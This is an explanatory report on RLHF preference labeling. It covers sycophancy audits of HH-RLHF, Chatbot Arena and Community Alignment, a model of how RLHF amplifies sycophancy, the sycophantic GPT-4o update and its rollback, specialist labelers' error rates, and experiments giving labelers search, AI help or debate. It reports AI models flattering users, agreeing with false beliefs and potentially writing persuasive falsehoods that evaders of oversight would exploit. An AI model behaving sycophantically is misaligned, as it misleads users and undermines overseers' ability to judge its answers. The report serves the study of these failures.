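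Labelers' preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. On valid factual claims, the preference gap was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. For claims that called for a challenge, the gaps were close to zero (last column of the table). Preferred answers were also less likely to challenge a user who was right. A simple account of sycophancy is that labelers like agreement and so teach models to flatter. If that were the whole explanation, they would also clearly prefer agreement when the user is wrong.

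Some of the data fit the simple account better. On invalid claims about morals or relationships, preferred answers were more agreeable by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, compared with 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Even in Community Alignment, American annotators favored agreement with false factual claims by 10.1 points, though this is based on only 375 comparisons.

The grader adds some uncertainty. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other AI graders, the gaps were in the same direction in all three datasets, but the graders often disagreed about which answer in a particular pair was more agreeable. The researchers also didn't train any models on these labels, so they didn't measure how much sycophancy the labels would produce.

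Correct labels might produce some sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when many users' claims are valid, labelers can have good reasons to reward agreement, but their labels can still teach a model to favor agreement in general. Suppose nine in ten users are right about their illnesses, and labelers correctly prefer the replies that confirm this. A reward model could learn to score confirmation highly, even for the tenth user, who wants antibiotics for a cold. Better-educated labelers wouldn't prevent this, because none of the labels is wrong. The researchers suggest rebalancing the data so that pressure to agree isn't concentrated in cases that need a correction.

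### Why the audit doesn't rank the labelers

The annotators for these datasets judged different material, so the table doesn't show that Community Alignment's annotators are the least susceptible to flattery. About 92% of the HH-RLHF examples contain factual claims, compared with 59% in Community Alignment, where users talk much more about themselves.

The answers also differed between datasets. In Community Alignment, the two answers were equally agreeable in 70% of pairs, which leaves less room for a gap. Excluding ties removes the difference between HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, but not the difference between them and Community Alignment. The preferred answer was the more agreeable one in about 59% of the remaining pairs in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, compared with about 52% in Community Alignment.

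Different instructions could explain what remains. Anthropic asked crowdworkers to pick the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote for whichever answer they like, while Community Alignment's designers set out to study diverse values. People can also interpret the same word differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues note in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive.

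The choice of annotators matters too. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Researchers can't use the three datasets to separate the effects of annotators, prompts and instructions, because that would require giving the same pairs and instructions to different groups, which the datasets don't include.

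### How training can enlarge a small bias

A two-point gap sounds harmless, but reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whatever earns a higher score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a model more sycophantic. Let p be the chance that the model agrees with a user's false belief before this training. Let g be the average score of its agreeing replies minus the average score of its corrections, and let β measure how hard training pushes towards high scores. For a small β, the change in the chance of agreement is approximately

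β × p(1 − p) × g

The model becomes more sycophantic if agreeing replies score higher on average (g is positive) and less sycophantic if corrections do. A biased reward has little effect on a model that already rarely agrees. Because of the middle term, the same β and g will move a model that agrees half the time about 13 times as far as one that agrees 2% of the time.

The labels determine g. Take every pair of one agreeing reply and one correction, and let P be the share of labelers who prefer the agreeing reply. If the reward model fits the labels perfectly, g is the average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over these pairs. Suppose that 60% of labelers prefer agreement in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% do in the tenth. The average is then

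(9 × 0.405 − 4.595) / 10 = −0.09

Most labelers chose agreement in nine of the ten pairs, but the reward still slightly favors correction because those preferences were mild and labelers rejected agreement almost unanimously in the tenth. Counting how often labelers favor agreement can therefore mislead readers about what a model will learn, and this also applies to the gaps in the audit.

Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on questions in which the user suggested or defended a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Best-of-N sampling made replies more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others. This may help explain why Sharma and colleagues had found that optimizing for the Claude 2 reward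 model increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others. Sharma and colleagues had also found sycophancy before reinforcement learning began, so preference labels can't be its only source.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI finished releasing a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began rolling it back on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

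The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because the update also included other changes, some of them to memory and data, nobody can say how much the ratings alone contributed. A few days earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

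Before the release, a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage, and its other tests looked good. OpenAI went with the users' reaction and later called this the wrong decision.

The testers were experienced model designers who knew OpenAI's written principles well. Some worried about the model's tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. Their expertise was in how models should behave, so we can't learn much from the episode about whether doctors or lawyers would give better labels. It does show that expert judgments aren't enough if the developer gives more weight to a larger and more enthusiastic group.

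Later experiments also found that users like agreement, at least in personal conversations. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

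People seem to reward flattery only up to a point. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model several sets of instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions, the model's accuracy was 81.9% when told to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special instructions and 8.7% when told to be highly sycophantic. Real users who discussed policy or drafted emails with these versions found the accurate one less respectful and less satisfying, but they didn't rate the sycophantic versions significantly above the ordinary one. Users apparently disliked an assistant that held to its position more than they enjoyed extra praise.

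### What better-educated labelers would change

Shapira and colleagues give two reasons why a labeler might reward agreement with a false belief. The labeler may share the belief, or may know it is false and still favor the reply that seems more supportive. Educating labelers helps mainly when they share the belief.

Replacing the crowdworkers in the misconception experiment with specialists would therefore probably improve the results. A doctor is unlikely to believe a paragraph claiming that celery juice cures autoimmune disorders, one of the 266 items. A reward model trained on doctors' labels should also score fewer false medical replies above corrections that include explanations. The gain would depend on matching specialists to subjects, since most people with neuroscience training in the survey by Macdonald and colleagues still believed in learning styles. It would also shrink as models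 learned to write falsehoods that specialists can't detect. Sharma and colleagues mention AI assistance for labelers and debate between models as possible remedies.

A labeler who knows the truth but prefers the kinder reply is a different problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used AI judges to separate the effect of instructions from that of knowledge. For each of 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, they had the AI model Claude Opus write two sets of grading instructions, one emphasizing the value and one emphasizing its opposite. They then trained a small model under each set. After 1,000 steps, models trained to the emphasized values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for models trained to the opposite values. For all 20 values, the rate was higher when the instructions emphasized the value.

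The judge knew the same amount in both cases, so the difference came from the grading instructions. The researchers chose values likely to have this effect, so three points isn't a typical figure. But specialists told to reward supportive replies could make the same trade.

Better-educated raters would probably not have helped much with GPT-4o either. Most of the behavior OpenAI described, such as fueling anger, wasn't a factual error that a specialist could catch by looking it up. The users who gave a thumbs-up were also rating replies to their own messages. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that bias is strongest in this situation, because people who hold a false belief are then judging whether a reply should correct it. If so, having someone else label the conversation could help even if that person were no better educated.

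The audit tests this idea only weakly. Chatbot Arena visitors judge answers to their own questions, and they rewarded agreement with invalid moral claims much more than HH-RLHF's crowdworkers did. But the two datasets had almost the same gap for inappropriate agreement overall, and they differ in too many other ways to isolate the cause.

Adding more labelers won't remove a preference for supportive replies if most labelers share it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises a similar concern about working conditions, which can bias many raters in the same direction. Checks based on agreement between raters can miss this kind of bias.

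To find out which problem it has, a developer could show specialists and crowdworkers the same pairs of replies, asking some people in each group which reply is better and others which is more accurate. If specialists judge accuracy well but still choose the agreeable falsehood as the better reply, the developer should change the question before hiring more specialists.

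## The turn to specialist labelers, and how often specialists are wrong

Since 2025, AI companies have spent heavily on doctors, lawyers, scientists and other professionals to help train their models. Early RLHF projects chose most of their labelers for qualities other than professional expertise, such as agreement with the researchers or skill at holding a varied conversation.

### Agreement, variety or expertise

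OpenAI's researchers wanted labelers who judged as they did for InstructGPT, their 2022 project to make GPT-3 follow instructions. According to Coyne's account of the screening, candidates ranked model outputs and wrote replies to sensitive prompts. The researchers compared the rankings with their own, graded the replies, and used 75% agreement as a soft cutoff. They said openly that they were aligning the model to their own preferences.

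Such a screen removes careless people but is weak against misconceptions. A candidate who believed one popular myth and otherwise thought like the researchers would still agree with them on 39 of 40 comparisons, or 97.5%. The screen can even penalize correct answers. If the researchers believed that antibiotics cure colds, a pharmacist who knew they don't would lose a point.

For the helpfulness data that Anthropic released the same year, the researchers chose crowdworkers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. They did not filter workers by agreement, but they banned a few whose work was very poor and let the rest decide what "helpful" meant. Coyne quotes their hope that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give about as good a return as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. Diverse data may well offset individual slips, but it is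 unlikely to correct misconceptions that many workers share.

For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang et al., 2025), NVIDIA recruited labelers by subject, using specialists for the technical material. They compared more than 40,000 pairs of answers covering general requests, science and engineering, programming, and languages other than English. Reward models trained on these labels scored 82.4% and 73.7% on two standard tests of picking the better answer, about ten points above the best earlier results. The specialists may explain some of the gain, but the prompts and answers also differed from those in earlier datasets. Without generalists' labels for the same comparisons, we can't tell how much the choice of labelers mattered.

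### How far the laboratories have moved

In August 2026 Amazon announced that it would close Mechanical Turk on September 30. The platform supplied crowdworkers for several of the studies described earlier, and its tasks typically paid a few cents. Amazon gave no specific reason for the closure, but PYMNTS's *Amazon Sunsets Crowd-Sourced Work Platform MTurk* (2026) quotes a labor organizer who said the platform had been in decline as workers left for competitors. According to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*, AI laboratories now tend to buy from vendors such as Scale AI and Surge AI, which employ vetted experts.

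The turn to specialists was visible at Elon Musk's company xAI because it employs many of its labelers directly. In autumn 2025 it dismissed a number of its "AI tutors", many of them generalists, and then sought accountants, finance experts, scientists and comedians. In 2026 it paused that hiring. Unnamed sources in Perfil's *xAI frena la contratación de especialistas para entrenar a Grok* called the pause temporary and attributed it at least partly to an overloaded human resources department, so it is weak evidence that xAI was dissatisfied with specialists.

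Most competitors hire through intermediaries. The best known is Mercor, a San Francisco company whose clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic and which hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. Investors valued it at about $10 billion in October 2025 and $20 billion in November 2026, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). In a post quoted in NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*, its chief executive, Brendan Foody, said the company had gross revenue of $3 billion a year and more than 100 customers.

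Counts of the experts are much less reliable. In March, Mercor (2026) claimed a network of over four million vetted experts, and its website now says more than five million. Yet *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article on pay in the industry from Dagens PS, reports that Foody spoke of just over 100,000 doctors, lawyers, engineers and researchers. Payments give a better idea of how much work gets done. Mercor says it pays its experts $4 million a day. At its average rate of $111 an hour, that buys about 36,000 hours of work, equivalent to about 4,500 people working eight-hour days. Most of the millions of experts Mercor counts have probably signed up but don't work regularly.

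Advertised pay shows the gap between the two kinds of labor. Bloomberg reported the $400 and $170 rates below, which PYMNTS relayed in *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*. The other rates come from Dagens PS.

| Work | Advertised or average pay per hour |
|---|---|
| Civil rights attorney | up to $400 |
| Physicist (condensed matter) | $170 |
| Doctor, through Mercor | $110–250 |
| Lawyer, through Mercor | $60–150 |
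| Average AI trainer, all kinds of work | $31 |
| Simple tasks | $12–25 |

Some workers receive far less than recruiters advertise. Dagens PS cites a Finnish broadcaster's report that one company promised Swedish-speaking labelers €26 an hour or more, while workers described pay of close to €3. Rates for professionals also vary widely, so two companies that say they use lawyers may be hiring very different ones. *The AI Training Rate Card*, published by the job board AITraining.jobs, found on December 4, 2026 that typical advertised rates for law, medicine and finance ran from $24 on one platform to $300 on another.

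Much of this money also pays for work other than preference labeling. Mercor's experts write clinical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems hard enough to make a model fail, and then correct the model's answer. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* profiles Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Florida. She belongs to a team of 40 that writes assignments based on fictional families, such as compiling the developmental history of a pupil who needs special support. A separate team reviews the model's responses.

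Laboratories have moved a great deal of spending towards professionals, but that doesn't establish who now supplies most of the labels. Generalists remain common. Experts make up only 30% of participants on Prolific, the platform that supplied crowdworkers for two of the studies described earlier. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models, but also calls data collection one of the most opaque parts of the process. As of 2026, no open model comes with both its complete human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Outsiders also don't know how companies balance human labels against AI-generated ones.

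Even the companies may not always know whether a label is the specialist's own work. Mercor makes its contractors install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI to critique the AI, and a spokeswoman told Mint that the company had caught some doing so. A label from a dermatologist paid $250 an hour could therefore be another model's output and repeat that model's errors.

### One doctor's guide for thousands of answers

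During training a model may write thousands of answers to the same medical question, and no developer can pay a doctor to read them all. The doctor can instead write a rubric, a scoring guide that lists what a good answer should and shouldn't contain and gives points for each item. Another model then checks every answer against the rubric. DeepMind's researchers moved toward this method in 2022, as Coyne notes, when they asked labelers whether a reply had broken particular rules, such as one against offering financial advice. Laboratories now want rubrics more than raw text, according to the summary of Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*.

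OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) tests how models handle health questions. For its 5,000 conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 different criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. An answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the highest possible total.

A guide for the question about antibiotics and colds might give 8 points for explaining that antibiotics don't act on viruses, 5 for saying when to see a doctor, and −9 for recommending the drug. The correct reply could earn all 13 points. A warm, fluent reply that recommended the drug but also said when to see a doctor would get −4. The guide gives no points for warmth, so it also deals with labelers who know the truth but prefer the kinder reply.

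The savings can be large. Suppose a doctor earns $125 an hour and spends one hour on a guide that a model then applies to 10,000 answers. The doctor's time costs $125, or just over a cent per answer. Having the doctor spend five minutes on each answer would cost about $104,000.

Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. OpenAI compared its automatic grader, GPT-4.1, with physicians who had judged the same answers against the same criteria. The grader's agreement with them was about 0.71, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0.5. On five of the test's seven themes, this was higher than the average physician's agreement with other physicians. The grader seems to be an acceptable substitute for a doctor at this task, but disagreement among doctors limits how precise any such score can be.

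Scoring guides mostly save experts' time by applying one doctor's knowledge to many answers to a question. Like the list of known myths described earlier, they contain only what their author knows. A model gets no credit for a correct point the doctor has never heard of. If the doctor believes a myth and writes it into the guide, the grader will apply it to all 10,000 answers.

They can improve on a specialist's ordinary labels in a narrower way. A doctor who decides in advance what an answer must contain isn't reading a persuasive answer while deciding, and colleagues can review one guide far more easily than thousands of separate choices. This should bring labels closer to the doctor's most careful work, but it doesn't improve that work, so it matters how accurately specialists check claims in their own field.

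### Hidden errors in a specialist's own subject

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) measured this on "deep research reports", long reviews of the scientific literature that AI agents write after searching the web. They recruited PhD students in fields such as control theory, public health and education, each with reviewing experience and at least one first-author paper in the area. In an earlier trial, professors had often paid less attention to fine details.

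The conditions favored the specialists. They proposed the research questions, and each kept the three reports they felt most confident checking. They could consult the literature, they earned about $30 an hour on average, and full payment depended on passing hidden tests. The team obtained labels for 621 claims from 15 reports, which at three reports each implies that only about five people took part.

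The researchers already knew the answer for 143 of the claims. They made 120 of these by altering real sentences from the reports to introduce the kinds of mistake that AI agents make, such as a false or irrelevant citation, reversed cause and effect, or a finding stretched beyond the population it applied to. A researcher with little knowledge of the field can create reliable test items this way, because it is much easier to confirm that an edit introduced an error than to check an untouched claim. The other 23 were true and narrow, such as a single statistic with a citation that supported it.

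Without AI help, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, despite reporting high confidence. Ambiguity explains very few of their errors. About a month after the experiment, the researchers revealed the hidden claims and how they had made them, and the specialists accepted the intended answer for 99.3% of them.

The 60.8% figure doesn't measure the specialists' accuracy on ordinary claims, because most of the hidden claims were false. Someone who rejected everything would have scored 84%. The specialists were too trusting, but the totals imply that they caught between 53% and 73% of the planted errors. Excluding the planted errors, 27% of the claims in the test set were unsupported. On that mix, a specialist who accepted every true claim and caught 53% of the false ones would be right about 87% of the time, and about one in seven of the claims they approved would be false.

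Expertise was also narrower than job titles suggest. In the trial, a researcher who specialized in reinforcement learning for language models worked more slowly and made more errors on a report about document retrieval by such models, and a retrieval specialist had the same trouble with a report on reinforcement learning. Adding a second specialist helped less than expected because people working slightly outside their area often deferred to the first, which raises agreement without making the labels more accurate.

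Huang and colleagues propose a procedure called Audit-then-Score. An AI agent checks each claim and, if it disagrees with the current label, submits its own verdict with evidence. The specialist compares the two arguments and changes the label only if the agent's is stronger. The researchers ran three rounds with increasingly capable agents, and told the specialists that both the agents' verdicts and their own earlier labels contained mistakes.

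| Round | AI agent whose verdicts the specialists audited | Accuracy on hidden claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% |
| 1 | General-purpose agent using GPT-4.1 | 80.4% |
| 2 | The researchers' own agent using GPT-4.1 | 85.3% |
| 3 | The researchers' own agent using GPT-5 | 90.9% |

In the first audit, the agent alone was right on 73% of the hidden claims, and the specialists and agent together did better than either alone. The specialists adopted the agent's correct verdict on 32 claims they had got wrong, and they rejected its mistakes on 19 of the 23 claims where only they had been right. But the audit corrected none of the 16 claims that both had got wrong at the start. Later gains depended on stronger agents that brought new evidence.

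Part of the improvement may have come from looking at the same claims up to four times, since no group rechecked its labels without an agent. But the extra rounds took only 34.5% of the specialists' total time, because each round involved fewer disputed claims.

Huang and colleagues also had agents audit one another, and the combined verdicts were more accurate than the audited agent's alone. They plan to maintain their dataset mainly through these audits. Experts would return for periodic checks, including whenever revisions have changed more than 5% of the labels, in case the answers drift towards the agents' own habits.

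### Wrong keys and unclear questions

Expert-written tests are another way to measure how reliable specialists are, because other experts can check the answer keys. An error in a key may be a mistake about the subject, but it may also come from a vague question or a copying error, which more knowledge wouldn't have prevented.

MMLU, for years the standard test of models' general knowledge, consists of multiple-choice questions that students gathered from exam and study materials online. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) rechecked 5,700 of them, 100 from each of 57 subjects, and released the result as MMLU-Redux. They estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain an error, and they found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked. These errors include unclear questions and badly presented options as well as wrong answer keys, so experts' factual mistakes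 account for only part of the 6.49%.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) was meant to be much harder. Specialists from around the world wrote its 2,500 questions, and the organizers kept only those that leading models failed. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* (2025), from FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for science, examined the chemistry and biology questions. FutureHouse's AI agent searched the literature, and human experts then reviewed a sample. They judged that published research contradicted 29% of the answers and supported 51%. The remaining 19% depended on assumptions or opinion.

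One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the answer key gives oganesson, an artificial element. Physicists have made only a few atoms of it, each of which lasted a tiny fraction of a second, and theory suggests that it would be neither a gas nor chemically noble. The question's writer evidently knew about oganesson, so a deeper knowledge of chemistry might not have prevented this flawed trick question.

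The exam's organizers later ran their own review of the biology, chemistry and health questions and reported that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. In 2026, *HLE-Verified* reviewed all 2,500 questions in the exam. It approved fewer than 700 unchanged, revised and approved more than 1,100, and set aside 689 as uncertain. These figures aren't a direct count of wrong answers, because the project also checked the wording of the questions and the reasoning given for each answer.

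Some of the high error rate comes from the way the organizers chose questions. Suppose that specialists submit wrong answers for only 5% of questions, and that these always make the models appear to fail. If the models also fail 15% of the sound questions, then 26% of the questions that pass the filter will have wrong answers:

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.15) = 0.26

So the specialists could be right 95% of the time and still produce the 29%. The organizers also told reviewers that they didn't have to fully verify an answer if doing so would take more than five minutes. Companies that pay professionals for problems a model gets wrong face the same difficulty, and it grows as models improve. If the models in this example failed only 2% of sound questions, 72% of their apparent failures would be the specialists' mistakes.

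Older comparisons of models with experts need rereading for a similar reason. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared labels from experts in finance, law and biomedicine with labels from 2024 and early 2025 models given the same guidelines. Four of the models matched the experts' consensus on 64% to 69% of items on average. The researchers concluded that models lagged notably behind human experts, but their method counts every disagreement with the consensus as the model's error.

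Huang and colleagues' agent disagreed with 29 of 188 labels in SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, which gave it an apparent accuracy of 84.6%. After experts reviewed the disagreements, the estimate rose to 94.7%. On Factcheck-Bench, which contains claims from chatbot answers, the estimate rose from 82% to 93%.

Many of the disputed labels came from taking too narrow a view, not from ignorance. SciFact marked as true the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer, based on one Swedish study of the gene's common variants. The agent objected that geneticists think certain rarer variants moderately raise the risk, and the same study had found such a variant slightly more often in patients. These revised accuracies are probably somewhat too high, because the reviewers looked only at disagreements, so any error the agent shared with the original labelers still counts as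 a correct answer.

### When the professional is less accurate than the model

Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who trains models for Surge AI, said he wrote problems that seemed certain to defeat every model for two years. According to Dagens PS, he entered one into the latest ChatGPT and got the answer within half an hour. A mathematician can still check such a solution, but a doctor may find a wrong diagnosis as plausible as the right one.

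In October 2026, *Building Medical Superintelligence* presented Microsoft's comparison of an AI system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time, while the physicians were right 36% of the time, even though they could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

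Suppose a developer used such physicians as labelers, and each rejected any diagnosis that differed from their own. They would reject a correct diagnosis from the system at least 47% of the time on the hard cases and at least a third of the time on the emergency cases, so training on their labels would lead the system to make more mistakes.

Real labelers might do better than that. They would see the system's reasoning and might recognize a diagnosis they hadn't thought of, much as the specialists in *DeepFact* accepted most of the correct verdicts that contradicted them. The physicians were also generalists, and a cardiologist would presumably do better on heart cases. But the journal's hardest cases cross specialties, and a developer wouldn't know which specialist to call until the case was diagnosed.

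OpenAI had seen an earlier sign of the same limit while preparing *HealthBench*. It asked physicians to write the best reply they could, starting from several models' answers. The physicians improved on the answers from September 2024 models, but not on those from April 2025 models. The scoring may have favored the long, thorough answers that models tend to write, though physicians had written the scoring criteria.

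Microsoft needed cases with known diagnoses to show that its system was better. To check the system on an undiagnosed patient, a developer would have to wait for a biopsy, a response to treatment or some other result that doesn't depend on a doctor's opinion.

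## Experiments that give labelers more time, search or AI help

A developer that can't find labelers who know enough to check a model's answers can still give the labelers it has more time, a search engine or an AI assistant. Researchers have tried all three, mostly with people who have no special training. Similar kinds of help improved judgments in some experiments and made them worse in others.

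### Searching before judging

The two crowdsourced fact-checking experiments described earlier, by Allen and colleagues and by Godel and colleagues, gave different results on how close lay people come to professionals. *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues, 2021) reused articles from both and varied what raters had to do. Some Mechanical Turk workers opened an article and rated how misleading it was, from 1 to 7. Others first searched for evidence and submitted the best link they found. A third group instead reviewed up to four of the searchers' links, including those most popular with liberals, moderates and conservatives. Each article received 54 ratings under each procedure.

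Four journalists who had just completed a selective fellowship also searched for evidence and rated the same 368 articles. The researchers measured how well a group's average rating predicted the ratings of a journalist outside the group. One journalist's ratings correlated with another's at 0.65, and the average of three journalists' ratings correlated with the fourth's at 0.73.

| | No research | Own search | Other people's links |
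|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of one rater with one journalist | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Raters needed to match one journalist | 7.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Raters needed to match two journalists | over 54 | 7.1 | 13.6 |
| Raters needed to match three journalists | over 54 | 15.2 | over 54 |

Even 54 raters who did no research did worse together than two journalists, while about 15 raters who ran their own searches did as well as three journalists. Reviewing other people's links helped a single rater as much as searching did, but in groups of five or more the searchers did better. Resnick and colleagues suggest that people who read the same few links tend to make the same mistakes, which averaging their ratings can't remove.

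Reading more of the article may also have helped. Allen and colleagues' raters saw only a headline and an opening sentence, and in a like-for-like comparison about fifty of them together did slightly worse than one fact-checker. In the newer study, eight raters who opened the whole article could together match one journalist without doing any research.

The raters who searched may have been more careful people to begin with, because everyone had to pass a short test before rating, and only 28% of those assigned to search passed, compared with 41% of those assigned to do no research. As in the earlier fact-checking studies, the professionals' own ratings also served as the answer key.

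### When searching raises belief in false stories

Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, got a much less encouraging result in five experiments. In the first, 3,006 Americans rated news articles within 48 hours of publication. The researchers encouraged a random subset to search online first, and treated the most common verdict of six professional fact-checkers as the truth. Participants who weren't encouraged to search rated about 30% of the false or misleading articles as true, and encouragement raised that figure by 5.7 percentage points.

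This increase would be larger after a majority vote. If people believed every false article at these average rates, a majority of five would accept about 16% of them without searching and 25% after searching.

In the second experiment, people rated an article, searched, and rated it again. Of those who had correctly called an article false or misleading, 17.6% changed their answer to "true". Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called one true changed their answer to "false or misleading". The researchers thought searches might work better once fact-checks had appeared, so they gave the same articles to new participants three to six months after publication. Searching still raised belief in the false articles by 6.6 points.

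In the fifth experiment, the researchers recorded the Google results people saw. Searches about false articles brought up at least one unreliable news site for 38% of people, compared with 15% for true articles. Belief in false articles rose among people who saw a substantial share of unreliable sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. The researchers didn't assign search results at random, so some of that difference may come from existing differences between the people.

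Search terms seem to have mattered a great deal. When people pasted in a false article's headline or web address, 77% of their searches returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. One article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Searches that included "famine" without "engineered" never returned an unreliable site, but 63% of those with "engineered famine" did, probably because reliable outlets don't use the phrase. People with less digital literacy were more likely to paste in the headline.

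The two studies are easier to reconcile when true articles are included. Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles, by 7.2 points in the first experiment and 2.1 in the second. Suppose a developer counts the label on a false article as correct whenever the labeler doesn't call the article true. Searching would then improve the labels overall if more than 44% of the articles were true, based on the first experiment's figures, or more than 77%, based on the second's. Resnick and colleagues measured how well raters told true articles from false ones across a mixed collection, and that measure can improve even if more people believe some of the false articles.

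Their raters also had to submit a link as evidence, and had passed a screening test that included questions on politics. Aslett and colleagues recruited most of their participants through an online survey firm. These differences may have helped the raters search better, but no one has tested each difference separately. Subject matter alone doesn't explain the disagreement. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people found misleading videos less credible after searching the internet. But Aslett and colleagues' fourth experiment, which used only articles about COVID-19, found that searching raised belief in false ones by 6.7 points.

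A labeler who looks up whether antibiotics cure colds will probably find a reliable medical site. Search is more likely to mislead a labeler who is checking an unusual false claim in a model's answer. If the labeler copies the model's wording into a search engine, the results may include the same unreliable pages the model learned the claim from.

### Asking an unreliable assistant

A search engine helps only if someone has published the answer. In the simplified sandwiching experiment mentioned earlier, Bowman and colleagues instead gave people a chat assistant. It was a language model with 52 billion parameters, and it often made mistakes. Surge AI recruited two groups of five people. Each person answered 100 multiple-choice questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it, and could not search the web.

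One group answered exam questions from MMLU, many of which require specialist knowledge that the group lacked. The other answered questions from QuALITY, a test about short stories of roughly 5,000 words. This group had five minutes per question, which was too short to read a story properly, since that takes 15 to 30 minutes.

| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person, unaided | 57.2% | 48.6% |
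| Vote of four people, unaided | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Excluded high scorer, unaided | 84% | 89% |
| Published estimate for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model scored about ten points higher than the model alone. They learned to trust it on isolated facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some restarted the conversation and asked about each answer option separately, to see whether its answers conflicted. On the stories, they asked for quotations they could look up in the text. These methods don't require knowing the answer, so they might also work on questions no expert can answer.

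The researchers excluded one person from each group for outscoring the model without its help. The one in the MMLU group, mentioned earlier, seemed to be exceptionally good at trivia, and the one in the QuALITY group at speed-reading. The excluded MMLU participant scored 84% alone, which was higher than the other four scored with the assistant, even after a vote. On these questions, selecting a better labeler would therefore have worked better than helping ordinary ones.

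Extra time would have helped much more on QuALITY than on MMLU. People with unlimited time get about 93.5% on QuALITY, so most errors under the five-minute limit came from haste. The MMLU group had no such limit and still answered only 57.2% of questions correctly without help.

The assistant also made people too confident. Their average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose only from 57% to 75%. When the combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right 81% of the time. Some participants had accepted plausible-sounding false claims because they couldn't check them.

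Voting also added less on MMLU when people had the model's help (2.6 points) than when they didn't (8.8 points). This might be because all four people relied on the same model and repeated some of its mistakes. But on QuALITY, voting added more with the model than without it, and 100 questions per test are too few to draw a firm conclusion. The researchers also revealed the right answer after each question, so people could learn which methods worked. They couldn't learn this way if nobody knew the answers.

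### One adviser or two

Bowman and colleagues' assistant made mistakes, but it was meant to help. RLHF could teach a more capable model to argue persuasively for false answers if labelers can't tell them from true ones. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate as a defense. Two advisers argue for opposite answers, and each can point out the other's errors to a judge. The paper compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time.

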